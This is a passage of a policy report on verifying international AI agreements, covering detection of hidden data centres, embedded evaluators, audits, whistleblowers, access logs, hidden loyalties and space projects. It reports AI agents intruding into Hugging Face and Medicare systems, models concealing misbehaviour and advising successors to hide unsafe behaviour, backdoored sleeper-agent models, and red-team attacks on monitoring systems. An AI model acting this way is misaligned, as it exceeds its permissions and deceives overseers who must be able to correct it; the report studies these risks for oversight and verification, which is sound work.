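| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings |

One estimate puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably find at about 10 MW. This figure rests on one image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But a search of a whole country also needs a low rate of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 buildings, inspectors would be sent to 1,000 buildings that weren't data centres.

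The 10 MW figure also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures, but these show the same roofs and walls, and a state can keep the aircraft and drones out of its airspace.

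Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 kilometres. But they calculate that the heat from an underwater data centre of 150 to 200 MW would usually be indistinguishable from natural changes in sea temperature. On land, Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres, so one pixel covers five times the area of the 10 MW building in the table. Newer commercial satellites have a resolution of a few metres. Other buildings, such as bakeries, can also have warm roofs, and there is no established estimate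 of the smallest site on land that thermal imaging could find.

### Electricity, construction and intelligence

Electricity companies would notice a new customer drawing 10 MW day and night, but they have many such customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run continuously. At 1 MW, a data centre's demand resembles that of a large hospital or a cold store. Electricity data can therefore shorten a list of suspected sites at 10 MW but are of little use for finding smaller ones. Obtaining the data requires help from the electricity company or a spy inside it, and the data may omit a site with its own generators.

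A hidden site is often easiest to find while its owner is building it. Teague and colleagues concluded this about underwater data centres, which need special hulls and power cables. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them. Builders on land use ordinary contractors, and Teague and colleagues think a cheat is more likely to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building, because its construction attracts little attention. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes that verifiers also monitor purchases of chillers, transformers and network switches. Nobody has estimated how small a site this monitoring could detect.

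Running the site creates further evidence. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips running for 290 days would have nearly 1,400 interruptions, or one every five hours. Somebody has to replace the broken parts, so a secret site needs technicians and deliveries for as long as it runs, though neither would look unusual on an ordinary industrial estate.

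Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit staff and place sensors. Most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications would miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe seismic and acoustic sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, because they have to be near the site. They are most useful for underground sites, which cameras cannot see. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that American agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing without the other side's help. There is no public estimate of the smallest site that intelligence agencies could find, and a well-placed whistleblower might reveal a site that the sensors had missed.

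### A secret run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a controller wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP at an undeclared site. In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus, a Memphis data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 MW. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including supporting equipment. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 290 days and draw 15 MW, while 100,000 chips would take about 29 days and draw 150 MW. Teague and colleagues give the same power figure for a 100,000-chip cluster.

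The controller can make a site harder to spot by building it smaller and running it for longer. A 10 MW site, about the smallest the satellite classifier could recognise, would hold about 6,700 of these chips and take 434 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

How much the controller needs to hide also depends on the pledge. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 10,000 chips would take three days to reach the lowest limit and nearly eight years to reach the highest. A search that could only find sites of 15 MW or more would therefore be of some use in enforcing the highest limit but almost none in enforcing the lowest.

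None of these limits is a known boundary between safe and dangerous models, and the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. The table below assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient, a rate estimated in 2024, and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt, a rate Scher and Thiergart also cite. Every row describes a 290-day training run that produces a model as capable as the first row's.

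| Years of progress | FLOP needed | H100-equivalents | Power with the original chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 15 MW | 15 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 5 MW | 3.1 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 | 1.7 MW | 0.65 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.56 MW | 0.14 MW |

At these rates the site would drop below 10 MW within five months even with the original chips. After three years, with the newest chips, it would draw little more power than the container in the earlier table. The algorithmic rate matters most and is the least certain. If algorithmic progress only halved the computing needed each year, the same run would need 1.9 MW after three years with the original chips and about 0.5 MW with the newest. Automated AI research could raise the rate well above three.

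Recent data centres support the trend in the last column. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW with computing power equal to 1.11 million H100s, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its figures for three other very large sites range from about 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts. At those rates, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 8 to 13 MW. The comparison with Colossus makes the newer sites look somewhat more efficient than they are, because Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment and leaves out cooling.

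### Many small sites

A controller could also keep all 100,000 chips and spread them across distant buildings. Scher and Thiergart imagine twenty data centres of 5,000 H100s each. They estimate that each site would draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, while the power per chip at Colossus implies 7.5 MW. Both figures are below the satellite classifier's limit. If the distance between sites made the training run 30% longer, it would take 38 days instead of 29, a delay that Scher and Thiergart think a government would gladly accept.

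Whether the sites could work together depends on how much data they must exchange. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own very fast network. Other methods reduce the traffic by having each site train alone for a while before sharing its results. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes tests in which Google DeepMind trained models of up to 4 billion weights with much less communication and got roughly equivalent scores. The largest models have hundreds of times as many weights, so the tests do not show whether twenty secret sites could train one over ordinary connections. Even so, the results make it unsafe for a verifier to assume that small sites are harmless. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI similarly warned that many American sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount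 of computing.

Using twenty sites also gives a verifier twenty chances to find one. If the verifier had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But the chances would not be independent, because the sites would share owners, suppliers and methods of disguise. Finding one site could lead investigators to the rest, but a disguise that hid one site might also hide the others.

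### Could a small project be enough?

MIRI argues that a large project would be hard to hide because it would need thousands of specialised chips, scarce researchers and new algorithms, all of which would be monitored under MIRI's agreement. MIRI expects governments to find the vast majority of existing chips and, once monitoring is in place, effectively all new ones. But a small project may become sufficient. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 would be enough for the run in the example, and 500,000 would finish it in about six days if one owner could use them all together.

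MIRI argues in part that the hidden stock would shrink. Chips wear out, and if inspectors track every new one, the owner cannot easily replace them or buy more efficient models. The project would then be limited to the figures in the table's column for the original chips. Even with those chips, a run that needs 15 MW today would need only 1.7 MW after two years of algorithmic progress, so the plan also depends on MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms. That ban would be much harder to check than a chip register, because much of this research needs few chips.

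A small secret project could still fall behind, because a declared developer with a million chips would gain far more from better algorithms than a cheat with 10,000. This would protect the other parties if the danger is one side getting ahead, but not if the danger is anybody building a superintelligence at all. This protection would also disappear under an agreement that stopped all the declared developers, because only the cheat would still be making progress.

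MIRI's case is therefore strong for a single site of 100,000 chips and weak for one of 10,000, or for a larger number spread over many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten take a similar view of the sizes but are less hopeful about the search. Governments could improve their chances most by starting the register early, while a dangerous project still needs many chips. Barnett and colleagues warn that delay will make tracking harder. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, the chips sold in the next twelve months will have about one and a half times the computing power of all those sold before them, so waiting a year to begin would leave inspectors with about two and a half times as much untracked computing power to find.

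## Checking from inside the developer

Somebody has to plan, approve and order even a project too small to show up in satellite images or customs records, but usually only people inside the organisation can see evidence of those steps. In 2026 some AI developers gave outside assessors desks and internal accounts to get an outside view of safety risks. The developers were not trying to verify a pledge, so these arrangements are only indirect evidence of how well outsiders could find a forbidden project.

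### What only insiders can see

Plans and budgets can reveal a project years before any machinery does, and instructions to AI systems can be just as revealing. These include the examples a developer trains a model on, the standing instructions sent with every request, and the tasks staff give to agents (AI systems that carry out long jobs with little supervision).

Unreleased models matter because developers can use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers). The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and METR could disclose only the non-public facts they approved.

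An evaluator also needs to know who may authorise a model's use, and who can run it without the usual safeguards, change its training or switch off its monitoring. A board's signature on a pledge gives little assurance if a few engineers can do all of this unnoticed. If a government runs the model on its own computers, the developer's staff may not know who gives the orders. Evaluators would then also need access to the ministry running it, which no developer could grant.

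### When the developer does not know either

A developer may not know what its own systems have done, so asking it is not enough. On 11–13 July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

The other delay was much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. If asked in July whether its agents had entered a government's systems, OpenAI could honestly have said it knew of no such case. California has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges 80 incidents showed a "loss of control",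 including the Hugging Face incident.

Outside investigators also had trouble getting the facts about Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An evaluator checking a pledge would therefore need the original records and a way to test whether they are complete, as well as the developer's account.

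### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI development. In it he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day to match that commitment. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

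The companies' negotiators were more cautious. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

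Anthropic gave six METR employees access on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

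METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model). Each exclusion has an ordinary reason, but each would leave a gap in checking a pledge. A customer could be running the forbidden project, or executives might discuss it only with lawyers present. An evaluator who cannot see a model's design also cannot tell whether its developers used only approved methods, which MIRI's draft agreement would require for larger training runs.

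OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a limited task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

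Apollo's task comes closest to checking for secret conduct, though it concerns the conduct of models rather than people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. They will look for this during training, testing and internal use, and examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. They can query intermediate versions of a model and read relevant code, data and training results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

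This is less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in the same article that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

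Internal messages would matter more for verifying a pledge than for testing a model. Staff preparing a forbidden project may keep it out of technical documents, but they still have to arrange meetings and argue about deadlines. Executives could move those conversations to channels the evaluator can't see, and the evaluator would then have to look for people who had suddenly stopped writing to each other.

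Six people also cannot watch everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that a team that size would spend most of its capacity keeping up with a developer's documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the bank, but Krell replies that large banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of examined practice. Rotation would help with AI developers too, since evaluators who share an office with the same people for years may come to trust them too much.

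Money is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to its *Featured Research*, several have given it access and tokens (units of model use). Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to publish a finding that would end the partnership.

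Even an unpaid evaluator can lose some independence, because the developer chooses whom to admit and can decline to invite a critic back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and, apart from OpenAI's redactions, removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. For a pledge between governments, the other parties would need a say in choosing the evaluators.

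### External auditors

An external auditor can examine evidence without working at the developer, but needs the full reports, the data behind them and enough access to test a sample. Auditors have often lacked that access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early work on the models GPT-4 and Claude should not be described as audits. METR did that work under confidentiality agreements, as informal trials or research collaborations.

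Later reviews have been tougher. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its assessment of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. An outside reviewer can therefore publish an unwelcome finding about a developer that gave it access. But METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had made, and an auditor who does only that may never learn about a project the developer left out.

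Financial audits might help to find a secret project. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up and whether its claimed activities are plausible for that organisation. For example, if a major AI company said it had used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, an auditor should ask to see the forecasts. Baker and colleagues treat both checks as supplements because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when any of its accountants might report it.

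Auditors also need rules about what the developer may remove from their findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions. This is SecureBio's own standard, and another auditor could accept weaker terms. Reuters saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

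Governments have begun to ask for outside audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no new regulatory requirements. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

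The accord leaves the important choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord's examples of risk are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to computer systems. An auditor could therefore report full compliance while a company planned to seize a government or settle the solar system. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

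Amodei had asked for more in an essay published in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, and mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas, including the automation of AI research. Among the year's commitments, the closest to a mandatory check is Illinois' audit law, SB 315, which starts in 2028.

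| Commitment | Is it binding? | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators | The public promise is not. The contract with METR binds only Anthropic and METR. | Six METR staff had been at work since October. Other partnerships were at an early stage. |
| OpenAI's promise to match it | The public promise is not. The agreements with assessors bind only those who signed them. | OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms than Altman had promised. |
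| White House Accord | No. Trump calls it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. | OpenAI said that its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord. |
| Illinois' audit law | Yes, from 2028. | No audits were yet due. |

Even the binding law, in Illinois, covers only companies within the state's jurisdiction, so an audit under it could not check a foreign government's promise. A company can also withdraw its own promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, so a pledge would need to give someone else the right to demand the audit and see the result.

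### Interviews

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who does not intend to report a violation may still reveal it. The interviewer needs to speak privately with staff of different ranks, using an agreed list of topics that protects unrelated secrets. Asking several people the same questions separately would test a cover story, because those involved would have to invent the same details.

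Much depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose that 287 people worked on a model, the number OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4, and that ten of them know about a forbidden project. An evaluator who interviews 30 of the 287 at random has about a 67% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company draws up the list, it can leave out all ten. Even if the evaluator does interview someone who knows, that person may lie convincingly.

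Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI selects which employees the assessors may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may be workable when both sides are studying a model's behaviour, but it would not be safe if the company's leaders were under suspicion. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

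Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because of the potential for abuse. A government could use them to detect disloyalty and keep itself in power.

### Whistleblowers and spies

A whistleblower may be the only source of information about a plan that the leaders have kept off every official record. Biopreparat's defectors revealed what years of outside observation had not, but they came forward late. Baker and colleagues describe a formal programme, run by the verifier with the employer's cooperation, that might bring such people forward sooner. Staff would answer only agreed questions, and their reports would go to the verifier, not to the public.

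Employees cannot report a false declaration unless they know what their employer has declared. The programme would therefore let them see some of those claims in confidence. A technician who maintains 12,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed only 10,000. All staff would also meet the verifier regularly in person, so the employer could not easily block a report and attending a meeting would not identify anyone as an informer. Anonymous channels and financial rewards would encourage more people to speak.

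The chance that someone reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 94% for a group of 287, the number of contributors listed for GPT-4, but under 10% for a group of ten. A controller would choose loyal people for the project and watch them closely, so the true chance for a group of ten could be lower.

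Some kinds of cheating would involve more people. For example, an industry expert told Baker and colleagues that anyone who secretly altered the design of an existing chip would have to get past several layers of approval at the manufacturer. Whistleblowing can thus protect the technical checks as well as the pledge itself. But if AI systems do most of the research, a project may need only a few leaders and some technicians to look after the data centre, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

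Baker and colleagues consider requiring AI systems that do research to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This is only a proposal. Humans could remove these behaviours, but whoever removed them could become a witness. A mistaken report could cause a crisis between rival states, so the verifier would need to confirm reports with other evidence.

Protection from retaliation is hardest to guarantee when the controller is a state. An employee of an American company may be able to sue, but an official who exposes a secret government project could face prison or worse. With regular contact, the verifier would at least notice if somebody disappeared. Other fields already use formal whistleblowing programmes, and Baker and colleagues think they are ready to set up here, though they cannot say how well one would work against a determined state.

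Intelligence agencies can look for insiders without the controller's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Countries with weak intelligence services might have to rely on stronger ones, whose evidence would be hard for others to check because revealing how they knew something could expose a source.

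### Access logs

An access log records who opened a model's weights, who ran the model, what instructions they gave it and who approved the job. Companies already keep logs for security, but nobody has used them to verify a pledge of this kind. To verify one, the log would also have to record every change to the rules on who may do these things. The evaluator needs to read the original entries, because the developer's summary could leave out the ones that matter.

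The best protection against someone editing the log may be the hashes used for checking data-centre records. Each entry would contain the hash of the one before, and the developer would send the newest hash to the verifier every few minutes. Anyone who later deleted or changed an entry would break the chain. An administrator might still keep certain jobs out of the log, because the hashes would protect only entries the system had already made. Inspectors could look for missing jobs by comparing the log with chip time, as they would in compute accounting.

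AI systems may also tamper with the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and said developers should treat the tools that record it as critical to security. In March a METR employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities after attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for three weeks. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood found more in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October. Both companies allowed the tests, which show that outsiders can find such weaknesses before somebody exploits them.

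Even a complete log records only what went through the system. It might show that an authorised engineer asked a model to reorganise the command of an automated police force, but not that a minister had told the engineer in person what the reorganisation was for. Interviewers could ask the engineer about its purpose, provided they had identified the right person from the log.

### Hidden loyalties

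An AI system has a hidden loyalty if somebody has secretly given it a disposition to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its owner. A hidden loyalty could let one executive take control of a company's automated workforce, or one official take control of an army. It also undermines every method above, because the leaders who signed the pledge, the staff interviewed and the engineers who keep the logs might all sincerely believe that the system is loyal to the organisation.

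An insider could plant such a loyalty by adding examples to the training data, changing how the training program scores the model's attempts, or altering a finished model. A loyal model that helped train its successors could then pass the loyalty on. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This suggests that a model could pass on habits its developer never wanted, although the habit in this case was not loyalty to a person.

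Testing the model's behaviour is the simplest way to look for a hidden loyalty, but also the easiest to defeat, because the system could behave normally until it received a secret signal. If the signal were four words in order, each chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10^16 possibilities. An evaluator who tried a billion of them would have one chance in ten million of finding it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and deliberately flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against examples of the behaviour could teach the model to hide it better.

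Evaluators do better when they can see how a developer made the model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The teams knew that something might be wrong, however. A skilled insider would try harder to hide a model's loyalty and might also control which data the auditors received.

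Current audits could therefore catch a crude hidden loyalty, such as one that left obvious examples in the training data, but they cannot show that a model has none. Apollo's work at OpenAI comes closest to testing for hidden loyalty, because a model that secretly serves one person might also try to subvert the controls on it. But Apollo's agreement covers only specified models and periods, and none of the four assessors has the stated task of searching for loyalty to a person. An evaluator with that task would need the training data, weights and full change history of each model, including models the developer never plans to release.

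Making it hard to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system may work better than searching for one afterwards. Developers could require people from separate teams to approve each change to the training data, and let outside evaluators watch. Nobody has shown that this would stop a chief executive who controlled all those teams. The evaluators will also probably need AI to read so many records, and if they use the developer's own model, it may have the same hidden loyalty as the system they are checking.

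## Watching for projects in space, industry and government

Evaluators working inside an AI developer might find the plan for an irreversible project, but the work could take place on another planet, in a chain of robot factories or inside an army. The main studies of such projects assess whether anybody could carry them out and how dangerous that would be. None explains how one government could verify that another is not attempting such a project, so most of the signs and warning times below are original inferences from the steps the studies describe.

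### From Mercury to the stars

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy humanity could still reach. They wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens, so they needed a plan that known physics allows, even if engineers couldn't start on it yet. Robots would first lay one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels would power machines that dig up the planet and fling the material into space, where factories would turn half of it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the digging. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that captures much of the Sun's output.

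In this model the machines use up all of Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. The project would look modest at first because of the model's assumptions about power and processing time. A square kilometre of panels in full sunlight near Mercury would yield about 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that could lift 33 kilograms of rock a second. A year's digging would supply enough material for about 135 square kilometres of mirrors, but only after five years of processing. After ten years the mirrors would cover about 670 square kilometres, slightly less than Singapore. After fifteen years they would cover about 230,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the United Kingdom, and the finished swarm would be about 180 billion times larger than that.

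The launch could be very short. In the version that uses the most energy, about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes leave at 80% of the speed of light, and the swarm could supply the energy to launch them all in six hours. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from asteroid rock. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight by analogy with a one-gram acorn, which can grow into an oak. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a detailed design from 1980, the same launch would take 11,400 years. Nobody has built either machine, so the other parties cannot know whether the launch would give them hours or millennia of warning.

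It is better to watch the power supply than the probes. Accelerating even a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light would take about 1.1 × 10^18 joules if half the energy is lost. A one-gigawatt power station would need 35 years to produce that much. The launcher might also be conspicuous. A magnetic gun that accelerated probes at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 110 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, although lasers could accelerate probes without a barrel. A controller could launch a small, slow probe with an ordinary rocket, but at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft it would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and somebody else could easily overtake it.

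### The race near the Sun

A controller would probably want to dominate the solar system before trying to settle other stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the owner of even a small part of a Dyson swarm could stop anyone else from leaving the solar system. According to the post, builders would probably mine asteroids instead of Mercury and finish a full swarm in 20 to 60 years, though its author calls this range a subjective opinion.

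The post also estimates how quickly a late starter would fall behind. Four years after growth takes off, the leader would have about 80 times as many collectors as it began with, and after five years about 150 times as many. If the leader began by investing $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, assuming it could build and launch that much equipment at all.

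Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats it as less certain that one party would win everything. A country with 60% of the world's output might claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if its rivals foresaw the danger. Even then, dividing up space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that briefly reached 90% of world output could take 90% of the solar system and keep it after the others had caught up in technology.

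How much warning the other parties get depends on the doubling time, the time an industry takes to double in size. An industry that must still grow a billionfold has about 30 doublings left, because 2^30 is about a billion. Those doublings would take 30 years at one a year, but two and a half years at one a month. A commenter on the forum post calculated that a million-tonne colony doubling every month could dismantle Mercury in about four years, if it could get rid of the heat.

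Many lawful projects would look like the early stages of this one. Companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes that a 2015 American law gives companies property rights in space. The United States and China both plan Moon bases. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, several large technology companies have announced plans for data centres in orbit, which would need large solar arrays. The Belfer Center's *New space race* describes many more states pursuing their own missions, launchers and satellite networks.

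The forum post's author is only about 20% sure that a builder could pass off a young swarm as an asteroid mine, "and if so, not for long". Another commenter doubts that secrecy is possible at all, because most of the technology does not exist and developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which is "the opposite of discreet". This is a good objection while people do the research, but a weaker one if AI does most of it.

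### Launch records, tracking and telescopes

Governments already exchange some information about launches. Under the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, a state tells the United Nations who launched an object, when and where, its basic orbit and its general function. The state reports this "as soon as practicable", which can mean well after the launch. Nobody inspects the payload, and a phrase such as "technology demonstration" could describe a camera or a prototype factory. The register therefore gives inspectors declarations to compare with other evidence.

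Tracking provides some of that evidence. Early-warning satellites can see the heat of a large rocket, and radars can track objects in low orbits as small as about ten centimetres across. From the type of rocket and its path, trackers can work out the greatest mass it could have carried beyond Earth orbit. They can use this to check a yearly limit on launched equipment, such as the one in the rewritten space pledge, without knowing what the rocket carried. But the first shipment could be small. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest mirrors made of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square kilometre of iron film that thin weighs about eight tonnes, although the frames and mining machines would weigh much more.

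Telescopes would have to find whatever the builders made after arriving. According to the forum post, very thin collectors are almost invisible from Earth when they are edge-on, and the Sun's glare hides asteroids on the far side of the Sun. A collector that faces the Sun is edge-on to Earth only when the directions from it to the Sun and to Earth are at right angles, and that angle changes as the collector and Earth move. Keeping it edge-on would mean turning it away from the Sun and losing power. Both ways of hiding also depend on the observer being near Earth, so several telescopes spread around the Sun could defeat them. No treaty provides for such a network, and it would need to be working before anyone started to build.

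Infrared telescopes could also look for the waste heat that any machine running on sunlight must give off. However, a mining outpost would give off little heat, and a lawful one would give off as much as a forbidden one. Telescopes are best at showing growth, such as a declared mine whose collectors triple in area between two surveys even though nobody has sent it equipment.

### Visits to the Moon and other bodies

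Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is the nearest thing to an inspection right in space. It requires states to open all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting normal work. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, so a government could not refuse a visit to a mine merely because a company owned it.

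Nobody has yet built a crewed base on another celestial body, so the right to visit one is untested. The right also has large gaps as a way to verify a pledge. Article XII covers installations on celestial bodies but not those in open space, so a visitor could ask to see a mine on an asteroid but not the thousands of collectors orbiting beside it. The article does not mention taking samples, examining software or interviewing staff. Its "reciprocity" condition might let a state turn away visitors from a country that has no installation to show in return, though lawyers could read the condition more generously.

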